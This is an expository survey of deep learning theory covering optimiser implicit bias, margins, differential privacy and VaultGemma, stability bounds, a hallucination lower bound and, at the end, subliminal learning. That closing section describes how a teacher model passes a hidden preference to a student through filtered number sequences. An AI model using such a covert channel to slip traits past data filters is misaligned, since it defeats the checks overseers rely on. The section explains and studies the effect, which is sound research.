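w(t) = (−1, 2) + (2, 1) · ln(1 + 5t)/5

The direction tends to (2, 1), which gives the new input (−1, 1.5) a negative label, because −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. But during training the output on that input is 4 − 0.1 ln(1 + 5t), which stays positive until t is about 5 × 10¹⁶, when the loss is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Using a correct theorem about the limit can therefore lead to a wrong prediction of the network's label for every run of realistic length.

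With a fixed step size, progress slows as the gradient shrinks, so larger steps help. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove that step sizes that compensate for the shrinking gradient improve the convergence rate to log(t)/√t for linear models with exponential loss. *Implicit bias of any algorithm* (2020) cites a later proof of a 1/t rate. Nacson and colleagues also show that gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin direction for a large family of losses with tails that shrink faster than any polynomial, but not for losses with heavier tails.

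Soudry and colleagues use their theorem to explain why the loss on held-out data can rise while the error falls. They trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, the error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. In the linear theory, the growing weights make the loss on any misclassified example grow like log t, even if the decision boundary is improving. Someone who stopped training when the held-out loss began to rise could therefore end up with a worse classifier. The theorem does not cover this network, so the experiment is only suggestive evidence.

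### Other optimisers pick other classifiers

Suppose again that the only training example is (2, 1) with label +1, but training starts from zero. The gradient is always a negative multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves the weights along (2, 1). Sign descent increases both weights by the same amount, and coordinate descent increases only the first weight, which has the steeper slope.

| Procedure | Direction of the weights | Measure of size | Output on (−1, 1.5) |
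|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | Euclidean length (L2 norm) | −0.5 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | Largest weight (L∞ norm) | +0.5 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | Sum of absolute weights (L1 norm) | −1 |

All three procedures drive the training loss to zero, but gradient descent and sign descent produce weights that give the new input opposite labels. Each procedure's weight direction has the maximum margin under a different measure of weight size. If the weights have Euclidean length at most 1, the largest output on (2, 1) is √5 (about 2.24), reached by weights that point along (2, 1). If no weight may exceed 1 in absolute value, the largest output is 3, at (1, 1). If the absolute values of the weights may add up to at most 1, the largest output is 2, at (1, 0).

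This pattern holds in general for linear models. Steepest descent takes the step of a given size that lowers the loss fastest, and the three procedures differ in how they measure size. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) credits Gunasekar and colleagues (2018) with proving that steepest descent maximises the margin for whichever norm defines its steps. By contrast, Soudry and colleagues report that the final direction of AdaGrad, an early adaptive method, can depend on the starting point and the step size.

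Adam, the most common optimiser in deep learning, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the sum of the second's square root and a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. If the gradient changes slowly, the ratio is close to +1 or −1, so Adam behaves like sign descent. Accordingly, analyses of linear classifiers found that Adam favours the L∞ margin when every step uses the full dataset.

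The stability constant ε complicates this result, because the gradients shrink towards zero while ε stays fixed. Once the gradients are far smaller than ε, Adam divides them all by nearly the same number and so becomes a form of gradient descent. According to *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved that Adam is biased towards the L2 margin, but other researchers later objected that ε is typically negligible throughout training.

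In the one-point example, Adam converges to gradient descent's solution in the limit, but any run of practical length ends with sign descent's. With ε = 10⁻⁸, sign-like steps from zero take the weights to about (6.1, 6.1) by the time the loss reaches 10⁻⁸. If Adam then switches to gradient descent, it has to add about six copies of (2, 1) before the label of (−1, 1.5) changes, and by then the loss is about 5 × 10⁻²². *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for full-batch Adam. When the updates start to resemble gradient descent, the classifier is still nearly optimal for the L∞ margin and, under a further geometric condition, some distance from optimal for the L2 margin. The proof doesn't cover mini-batches, constant step sizes or neural networks.

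Batch size can also change which solution training picks. Suppose two examples give gradients of 1 and 1 for one weight, and 3 and −1 for another. Both pairs average 1, so full-batch Adam moves the two weights equally. If Adam processes the examples one at a time with slowly changing averages, it divides each weight's average gradient by the root mean square of its separate gradients. This is 1 for the first weight and √5 for the second, so the second weight moves less than half as far.

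*Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, processing one example at a time, provably converges to the L2 maximum-margin classifier. For general datasets, the paper approximates this form of Adam with an algorithm whose norm depends on the data. By contrast, it proves that Signum, which is sign descent with momentum, converges to the L∞ maximum-margin classifier for any batch size. *Watch Your Step* (2026) adds that Adam's margin bias depends on the learning-rate schedule.

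AdamW's weight decay stops the weights from growing for ever. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) cites work by Xie and Li (2024) that relates AdamW to minimising the loss under a limit on the L∞ norm. In the one-point example, sign-like steps make both weights converge to 1/λ, the largest size that a weight decay of λ allows. This point has the lowest loss among all weights of size at most 1/λ. The direction is again (1, 1), but training converges to a finite point where the loss is still positive.

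Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps the directions in which the gradient matrix stretches vectors but sets the amounts of stretching, called singular values, to about 1. A gradient with singular values 2 and 1 becomes an update with singular values 1 and 1, much as sign descent turns (2, 1) into (1, 1). The corresponding norm is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. *From Geometry to Generalization* cites a 2025 theorem by Fan and colleagues that identifies the maximum-margin directions for norms of this family, but only for linear models with several classes.

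*From Geometry to Generalization* also warns that results about implicit bias do not by themselves show that one optimiser generalises better than another. In the example, gradient descent labels (−1, 1.5) negative and sign descent labels it positive, and the training data contain no information about which label is correct.

### Homogeneous networks and KKT points

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies its output by cᴸ for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms (trainable constants added inside the layers) are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. Networks with residual connections generally are not, so the theorems below do not cover ordinary transformers.

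Since larger weights give larger outputs, we compare networks by their normalised margin, the smallest value of yₙf(xₙ; θ) divided by ‖θ‖ᴸ. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assume that the network is homogeneous, that the loss has an exponential tail, and that training reaches a loss low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. They prove that from then on, under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, the loss tends to zero, and the weights grow without limit. They prove similar results for gradient descent with small steps, but only for smooth networks, which excludes ReLU networks.

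Lyu and Li left open whether the weights converge in direction. For some smooth homogeneous functions, the direction keeps turning forever under gradient flow. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, rule this out for networks built from standard layers such as linear, convolutional and ReLU. Their theorem holds for any width and any starting weights from which training reaches the required low loss.

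The final direction is that of a KKT point (named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker) of this problem: minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yₙf(xₙ; θ) ≥ 1 for every example. At a KKT point, θ satisfies these constraints, and

θ = Σₙ λₙyₙ∇f(xₙ; θ)

Every λₙ is zero or positive, and λₙ is zero whenever yₙf(xₙ; θ) is greater than 1. So the theorem guarantees that the trained weights are, up to scale, a combination of the gradients on the examples with the smallest margin. Lyu and Li also show that, if the network is smooth, the weights have the maximum margin for the neural tangent kernel at the end of training. In the lazy regime we can calculate the kernel before training starts, but this kernel depends on the final weights.

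A KKT point is not necessarily the best solution. To first order, no small change can shorten θ without breaking a constraint, but a large change might, and so might a small change through its second-order effect. Every KKT point has the largest margin in linear classifiers, but in deeper networks it may not even be a local optimum, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) note in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*.

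A model with two weights shows how much this leaves open. Let its output be

f(x) = φ(u₁)²x₁ + φ(u₂)²x₂

where φ is the ReLU, and train it by gradient flow on the example (2, 1) with label +1. The result depends on the signs of the starting weights, which we take to be random:

| Start | Probability | Final classifier | Normalised margin | Label of (−1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ positive | 1/2 | (1, 0) | 2 | Negative |
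| u₁ negative, u₂ positive | 1/4 | (0, 1) | 1 | Positive |
| Both negative | 1/4 | None, as the output stays at zero | – | – |

If both weights start positive, u₁ grows at twice the percentage rate of u₂ and eventually dominates. If u₁ starts negative, its gradient is zero and it never moves. The classifiers (1, 0) and (0, 1) both correspond to KKT points, but the second has half the margin of the first, and raising u₁ slightly above zero would increase that margin. The theorem holds for both runs, so it can't determine which label the trained classifier gives (−1, 1.5).

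The architecture also changes which solution training picks. Even from a favourable start, gradient flow reaches (1, 0) on this model but (2, 1) on the plain linear classifier. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ in this model are squares that add up to the squared length of u, so a short u means a small sum of coefficients. That sum is the L1 norm, the measure that coordinate descent uses for the linear classifier.

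Theorists have extended these results to other optimisers. According to *From Geometry to Generalization*, steepest descent on homogeneous networks generally converges to KKT points of the margin problem for its own norm. A 2026 paper extends this to normalised and momentum versions of sign descent, Muon and Adam. These theorems also don't guarantee the largest margin.

### Low rank in matrix factorisation

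Deep linear networks multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinear functions in between, so they compute linear functions, but the weights interact during training. For classification with two classes, depth can make no difference to the solution. Nacson and colleagues prove that gradient descent on linear networks of any depth converges to the same L2 maximum-margin direction.

Depth has a larger effect in matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Suppose we write the matrix as a product W₂W₁ and train both factors to fit the known entries with squared error. Gradient descent tends to find a low-rank matrix, one whose rows are all combinations of a few rows, when the starting weights and steps are small. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that training always finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values.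 In 2019, Arora and colleagues conjectured that no norm could describe the bias.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, settled the question with a two-by-two matrix. The known entries are 1 in the upper right, 1 in the lower left and 0 in the lower right. The missing entry z can take any value:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
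| Row 1 | z | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The nuclear norm and several other standard norms are smallest at z = 0. Every solution has rank 2, but as z grows, the second singular value shrinks to zero and the matrix approaches rank 1. Minimizing any of these norms therefore conflicts with bringing the matrix close to rank 1.

The determinant of a solution is z × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. Razin and Cohen prove that under gradient flow the determinant never changes sign if the factors start out balanced, as standard small random weights approximately do. If the determinant starts positive, z times the lower-right entry must remain larger than the product of the other two entries. That product approaches 1 while the lower-right entry approaches 0, so z and every norm of the matrix go to infinity as the loss goes to zero. Once the known entries are all within 0.01 of their targets, z is at least 98 in absolute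 value.

For a wide range of random starting weights, the determinant starts positive with probability one half, and making the weights smaller does not change its sign. The theorem does not cover runs in which the determinant starts negative. It also assumes that the loss reaches zero. Razin and Cohen prove this only for two factors and one particular kind of start, though it also happened in their experiments.

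The bias that causes this divergence is useful if the true matrix has low rank. Suppose that the lower-right entry is 0.01 instead of 0. The only completion of rank 1 then has z = 100, because 100 × 0.01 = 1 × 1. A preference for small norms would instead give z close to zero. Razin and Cohen found a similar preference for low rank in experiments with tensors, which extend matrices to more than two dimensions and correspond to a class of nonlinear networks. They suggest that some notion of rank may explain generalisation in modern networks, but this remains a hypothesis.

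### What counts as simple

The theorems support a version of the common summary of implicit bias as a preference for simple solutions, but "simple" means something different in each theorem.

| Setting | What a simple solution has | What else can change the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, gradient descent | Short weight vector for a given margin | Tail of the loss |
| Linear classifier, full-batch Adam | No large weight for a given margin | Batch size, ε, step-size schedule |
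| Homogeneous network, gradient flow | Short weight vector, compared only with slightly different weights | Starting weights |
| Matrix completion with factors | Rank close to the minimum | Sign of the determinant at the start, size of the starting weights |

These measures apply to the weights, so they depend on how we encode the problem. Suppose x₂ is a length and we switch from centimetres to millimetres. The training example (2, 1) becomes (2, 10), and the new input (−1, 1.5) becomes (−1, 15). Gradient descent now converges to the direction (2, 10), and its output on the new input is −2 + 150 = 148. The label changes from negative to positive although the objects are the same. Similarly, Soudry and colleagues point out that if we add an intercept to a linear classifier as an extra weight, training keeps the intercept small too, and the boundary differs from that of the standard maximum-margin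 classifier.

A proof that training favours simple solutions helps us predict a network's behaviour only if we know how simplicity is measured and which functions are simple by that measure. Theorists have worked this out for two-layer networks on some kinds of data.

### When the bias picks a fragile network

A linear classifier with a larger margin is more robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Lyu and Li suggested the same might hold for deep networks and observed noticeable gains in robustness from longer training. But Vardi and colleagues proved that for some datasets every KKT point is non-robust, even though robust networks exist.

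They explain the mechanism with d perpendicular training inputs of length √d, half of them positive and half negative. Two networks fit these data with one ReLU unit for each example. With d = 10,000, they compare as follows:

| | With thresholds | Without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Weights into the unit for example xⱼ | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Bias of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Output on each example, times its label | 1 | 1 |
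| Sum of all squared weights and biases | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Change that flips a label | At least 50 | 2.83 is enough |

In the first network, the bias keeps each unit switched off unless the input is close to that unit's own example. Removing the biases nearly halves the sum of squares, so the second network is better by the measure that matters for implicit bias. But without the biases, every other unit is close to switching on. An attacker can move a positive input slightly towards all 5,000 negative examples at once. The units for those examples then contribute −0.0004 each, or −2 in total, which turns an output of 1 into −1.

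The general theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained on nearly perpendicular inputs of length √d, with both labels well represented. With m training examples, a change of length order √(d/m) flips the network's prediction on any of them, whereas some networks that fit the same data withstand changes of order √d. The attack uses the same direction for every example, found by multiplying each training input by its label and summing the results. Vardi and colleagues prove that it works against every KKT point, regardless of the network's width and starting weights.

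The number of examples has to be small compared with d, and for random inputs it can be at most of order √d/log d. In experiments with up to 1,000 dimensions, the attack also worked with far more examples than that, and varying the width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. To get close to a KKT point, Vardi and colleagues kept increasing the step size and trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, so slow convergence to the limit is a concern here too.

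Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to new inputs. Their data come from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and all the points in a cluster share a label. If the training set has at least k(ln d)² examples and d is large enough, they prove with high probability that every KKT point has two properties:

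- It labels nearly all new inputs correctly, even if the network has far more weights than training examples.
- A single direction of attack, with a length of order √(d/k), flips the labels of nearly all new inputs, although there are accurate networks that withstand changes of length √d/8.

Frei and colleagues explain both properties by comparing the trained network with a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. This classifier is accurate, but its output on every input is sensitive to changes in the directions of all k cluster centres. A robust network would respond only to the nearest cluster. When the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is accurate and much more robust than the trained network.

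The KKT conditions may also create a privacy risk, because they tie the weights to particular training examples. Frei and colleagues cite Haim and colleagues (2022), who used this connection to reconstruct training data from trained ReLU networks.

These guarantees about a training procedure are strong because they apply to inputs outside the training data and don't require the network to be lazy or wide. They are also narrow, since they assume two layers, gradient flow and data in well-separated clusters. Under those assumptions, widening the network or redrawing the starting weights won't make the classifier robust. An engineer who wants robustness has to change something the theorem holds fixed, such as the loss, the data or the training procedure itself.

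## Guarantees that hold for any architecture

Changing the training procedure can make a guarantee much easier to prove. Differentially private SGD limits how much each example contributes to a training step and adds noise. This provably prevents any single example from having much influence on the trained network, for almost any architecture and dataset. Other theorems are similarly general and apply to ordinary training, but they cover only narrow quantities, such as the gap between training and test error or the rate at which a language model produces falsehoods.

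### What ε and δ mean

Suppose a training procedure M runs on a dataset d, and d′ is the same dataset with one example added or removed. Training is random, so M(d) and M(d′) are probability distributions over trained networks. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible trained networks,

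Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

For instance, S could contain all the networks that correctly complete the sentence "Ana's phone number is". If training without Ana's record produces such a network with probability p, training with her record produces one with probability at most e^ε·p + δ. The term δ allows for rare failures, and Abadi and colleagues recommend keeping it below 1 divided by the number of examples.

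The definition also limits what someone can learn by examining the network. If they start with even odds that Ana's record was in the training data, then by Bayes' rule, ignoring δ, what they see can raise those odds to at most e^ε to 1.

| ε | e^ε | Greatest possible certainty, starting from 50% | Greatest probability of an outcome that was one in a million without the record |
|---|---|---|---|
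| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1 in a million |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 1.6 in a million |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 7.4 in a million |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 0.3% |

The same ε can protect one kind of secret weakly and another strongly. At ε = 2, an observer could become fairly sure that Ana's record was in the data, but a phone number that was nearly impossible to guess would remain so. These are upper limits, and a particular network may reveal much less.

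### Clipping, noise and composition

One could train a network normally and then add noise to the final weights. Abadi and colleagues reject this because we generally can't calculate how strongly the final weights depend on one example, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the network. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, controls each example's influence at every step instead:

1. Include each of the N training examples in the batch independently, with probability q.
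2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch. If its length exceeds a limit C, scale it down to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the expected batch size and take an ordinary gradient step.

Adding or removing one example changes the sum in step 3 by a vector of length at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC in every direction, so the example shifts the distribution of the noisy sum by at most 1/σ standard deviations. With σ = 4 and even prior odds that the example was included, someone who knew every other gradient in the batch and saw the noisy sum could guess correctly at most 55% of the time. If q is 1%, the example is also absent from 99% of the batches.

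Clipping alone would not give this guarantee, because without noise, someone who knew the other gradients could subtract them from the sum and recover the example's contribution exactly.

A training run has many steps, and each reveals a little more. The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability with the example divided by its probability without it. Losses from separate steps add up, but they vary randomly and partly cancel, so their total usually stays well below the sum of the worst cases. Abadi and colleagues track the distribution of the loss with a method called the moments accountant, and prove that ε grows in proportion to q√T over T steps, for suitable settings. With q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵:

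| Steps | Passes through the data | ε, earlier composition theorem | ε, moments accountant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 9.34 | 1.26 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 24.22 | 2.55 |

Both columns describe the same training runs. For the shorter run, better mathematics alone reduced the factor e^ε from about 11,400 to 3.5.

The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss surface. Step 2 limits any vector the network produces as a gradient to length C, so the guarantee holds even if the loss has kinks, flat points or unlimited curvature, and even if training doesn't converge. It would also hold for networks built to run arbitrary programs, like those of Welper or of Abbe and Sandon. It holds against an attacker who has the final weights, knows the training algorithm and controls the rest of the data.

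The architecture still has to meet one condition, that each example has its own gradient. Batch normalisation violates this condition because it makes the output on one example depend on the others in the batch. The proof also assumes a correct implementation, and *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, warns that existing libraries make this hard to achieve and to audit. Trying several hyperparameter settings on the same data also uses up some of the privacy budget.

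### From digit classifiers to VaultGemma

Abadi and colleagues tested DP-SGD on small image classifiers. For their CIFAR-10 network, they reused layers trained on a similar dataset that they treated as public. In 2025, Google researchers released VaultGemma, a billion-weight language model that they pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), compares it with Gemma 3 1B, which was trained without differential privacy.

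| Model | ε | δ | Test | Score with privacy | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 1,000 hidden units | 0.5 / 2 / 8 | 10⁻⁵ | MNIST | 90% / 95% / 97% | 98.3% |
| Image classifier | 2 / 4 / 8 | 10⁻⁵ | CIFAR-10 | 67% / 70% / 73% | 80% |
| VaultGemma | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 39.1 | 61.0 |
| VaultGemma | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 |
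| VaultGemma | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | TriviaQA (factual recall) | 11.2 | 39.8 |

The largest of these gaps for VaultGemma is in factual recall, which is consistent with a method that limits what a network can learn from any one example. Gemma 3's newer architecture and training recipe may also explain some of the gap. The VaultGemma team puts the model's overall performance near that of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights that was trained without such a limit.

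Private training also needs very large batches. VaultGemma's noise has a standard deviation of 0.61C for each weight, so over a billion weights the noise vector has a length of about 19,000C. The 600 examples in a typical batch for the digit classifier could contribute at most 600C in total. VaultGemma's batches contained about 518,000 sequences on average, so the part their gradients have in common can exceed the noise. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than ordinary training.

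The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". For a ten-digit code that a model would otherwise guess with probability 10⁻¹⁰, the guarantee caps the probability at about 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which supports their reading. But the sampling scheme could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate example under the guarantee. For seven copies together, ε could be as high as 14, and the bound would then multiply the original probability by e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Information about one person may also be spread over many documents. Sinha and McKenna say that a guarantee for each user would be better where the data can be matched to users.

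The team also tested directly for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its continuation with the next 50 tokens. No continuation matched exactly or came within an edit distance of 10%, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had detectable memorisation.

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly released language model with fully private pretraining. *JAX-Privacy* reports that Google has privately fine-tuned models with several billion weights, but the only private pretraining it mentions is VaultGemma's. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also uses VaultGemma as its privately pretrained model. Private fine-tuning gives a much weaker guarantee, because it doesn't protect anything the model memorised during pretraining.

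### Algorithmic stability

If no single example has much influence on a network, the network can't do much better on its training examples than on new ones. A training procedure is uniformly stable with constant s if replacing one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most s. The expected test loss then exceeds the expected training loss by at most s.

The proof replaces a training example x with a new example z from the same distribution. On average, a network trained with x has the same loss on z as a network trained with z has on x. The gap between test and training loss is therefore the average change in the loss on x when z replaces x in the training set.

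Differential privacy implies a form of stability. Replacing a training example means removing one and adding another, so a loss between 0 and 1 can change by at most about e^(2ε) − 1. The bound is 0.22 for ε = 0.1, but about 54 for ε = 2, which is useless because the loss can't change by more than 1 anyway. Abadi and colleagues nevertheless observed only a small gap between training and test accuracy in their private networks.

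Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, prove that SGD is stable without added noise if training is short enough. Consider two runs that draw examples in the same random order from datasets that differ in one of N examples. Suppose that no example's gradient is ever longer than M. At each step, one of two things happens:

- With probability 1/N, the runs draw the example that differs. The distance between their weights then grows by at most 2ηM, where η is the step size.
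- Otherwise, both runs take a step on the same example. If the loss is convex and β-smooth and η is at most 2/β, this step can't move them further apart.

The expected distance after T steps is therefore at most 2M/N times the sum of the step sizes. The loss changes by at most M per unit of distance, which gives the bound that the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) reports:

gap ≤ (2M²/N) Σηₜ

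With M = 1 and a constant step size of 0.01, this is 0.02 after one pass through the data and 0.2 after ten passes.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, where a step on the same example can push the two runs apart. The distance can grow by a factor of 1 + ηβ, which is 1.5 for β = 50 and η = 0.01. After 100 such steps, it could be 4 × 10¹⁷ times as large. Hardt and colleagues avoid this explosion by requiring the step size at step t to be at most c/t, for some constant c. The runs stay identical until they first draw the example that differs, which typically takes many steps, and by then the steps are too small to separate them quickly. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

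gap ≤ (1 + 1/(βc))/(N − 1) · (2cM²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1))

Take β = 50, M = 1, 50,000 examples and ten passes through the data. The weights can travel no further than M times the sum of the step sizes:

| Constant c | Bound on the gap | Greatest distance the weights can travel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 3.1, so no information | 2.7 |

With a constant step size of 0.01, the weights could move a distance of up to 5,000 in the same number of steps. The bound is therefore informative here only when the weights stay very close to their starting point.

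A tighter proof can't completely solve this problem. The bound depends on gradient lengths, curvature, step sizes and the amount of data, and it still holds if the labels are random. Du and colleagues proved that wide enough networks can fit random labels, and a network that does so has a large gap between training and test loss. Any valid bound of this kind must therefore be large for every run whose settings would also allow the network to fit random labels. A more informative bound has to use some property of the actual data. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends the approach to another optimiser.

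### A lower bound on hallucination

Hardt and colleagues give an upper bound on a network's errors. For language models, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on how often a well-fitted model produces plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. The proof covers base models, which have completed pretraining on a large body of text but have had no later training.

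They treat a language model as a probability distribution p̂ over plausible statements, each of which is either valid or an error. The training text has distribution p and contains no errors. They then turn the model into a classifier. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from p, and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. The classifier accepts a statement if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. With V for the number of valid statements, the theorem is

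error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − κ

Here κ measures miscalibration (Kalai and colleagues call it δ). If A is the set of statements the classifier accepts, κ is the difference between the probabilities that p̂ and p give to A as a whole. The proof is short:

1. Twice the misclassification rate equals the probability under p of statements outside A, plus the fraction of all errors that lie inside A.
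2. Each error inside A has a probability above 1/E under the model. The fraction of errors inside A is therefore no greater than the probability that the model produces one of them.
3. The probability of statements outside A differs between p and p̂ by at most κ. Under the model, valid statements outside A have a total probability of at most V/E, and the rest of the probability outside A belongs to errors.
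4. Adding steps 2 and 3 gives at most the model's total error rate plus V/E + κ.

The argument uses only the probabilities, so it applies to any architecture and any way of producing the model. Training matters through κ. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂ over the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that κ is the size of the loss's slope when one scales all the probabilities in A up or down together. If κ isn't zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a model at a local minimum has κ = 0 if changing its weights can produce that rescaling. This is plausible for a large network, but no convergence theorem establishes it for real pretraining. As evidence, Kalai and colleagues cite OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show good calibration after pretraining and worse after reinforcement learning.

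The bound is easiest to interpret for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which no pattern can predict. Kalai and colleagues assume that each person's birthday is an independent random date, and that the training text for a given person either states it correctly or says "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of the N training examples that give a birthday for someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. With probability at least 99%, any training algorithm produces a model with

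error rate ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − κ

where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person. The singleton rate appears because it estimates how much the training data leave out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthdays in a large sample are for people who appear only once, then about 20% of the next birthdays will be for people who haven't appeared at all. A calibrated model has to give dates about as often as the text does, including for those people, and nearly all of its guesses about them will be wrong.

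For sr = 20% and κ = 0, the bound is about 8% with a million examples and 19% with ten billion. Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of at most about sr, so the bound can't be much higher in general. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

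The theorem does not make hallucination inevitable. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, so κ is large and the bound is uninformative. Later training could move a model toward answering this way, but Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests discourage it, since nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

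Later papers narrow the claim further. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) stresses that the theory covers arbitrary facts, not systematic ones, whose truth follows from rules a model could learn. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes vacuous for large training sets unless one adds an assumption about how probability is spread over the facts. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies a different trade-off, between a model's error rate and the fraction of a language it can produce. It constructs families of languages for which a model can produce a certain fraction of the language only if it hallucinates at a certain rate.

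Private training can make hallucination worse. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, on Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics mostly absent from its pretraining data. They then asked it to write those articles from their titles and measured the share of its claims that the originals supported.

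| Training | Supported claims, AI articles |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 31.6% |
| No fine-tuning | 32.9% |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning brought no measurable gain in accuracy on these articles. The model wrote false claims in place of rare facts, though Ramesh and colleagues had expected that private training might simply suppress those facts. They found that the noise flattens the model's predictions, which gives wrong words more of the probability. Limiting what a model learns from individual examples therefore doesn't teach it to abstain. The scores come from an automatic fact-checker that often disagreed with human readers, but the readers also found more unsupported claims with private training.

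### Why imitation can pass on hidden traits

Language models often learn from text that other models wrote. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a "teacher" model biased towards a particular animal could pass on this preference through sequences of numbers. A "student" model that started from the same base model and trained on those numbers came to favour the animal too, even though filtering had removed explicit references to it.

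They also proved a theorem about a single step of imitation, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises. We can derive it for squared error and a single output f(x; θ). Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and a small gradient step on some loss changes the teacher's weights by d. On any input x, the teacher's output then changes by about ∇f(x)·d. If the student takes one gradient step to imitate the teacher's new output on x, its weights change by

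u = η(∇f(x)·d)∇f(x)

The product of this change with the teacher's change is

u·d = η(∇f(x)·d)² ≥ 0

Because a square can't be negative, imitation never moves the student against the teacher's update, whatever the input. The teacher's step went down the gradient of its loss, so if u·d is positive and both steps are small enough, the student's step also lowers that loss, even though the student never saw the data that defined it.

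The two-weight linear model from the first section shows why the shared start matters. Let the teacher start at (0, 0) and move by d = (0.3, 0.4), which raises its output on (3, 4) from 0 to 2.5. The student then imitates the teacher on another input, with a step size of 0.5:

| Student's starting weights | Input for imitation | Student's output on (3, 4), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 → 0.45 |
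| (0, 0) | (4, −3) | 0 → 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | −1 → −2.05 |

If the student starts from the same point as the teacher, imitating the teacher on (1, 0) teaches it part of what the teacher learned about (3, 4), but imitating the teacher on (4, −3) teaches it nothing, because the teacher's output there didn't change. A student that starts from a different point can move away from the teacher on (3, 4) even as it gets closer on (1, 0).

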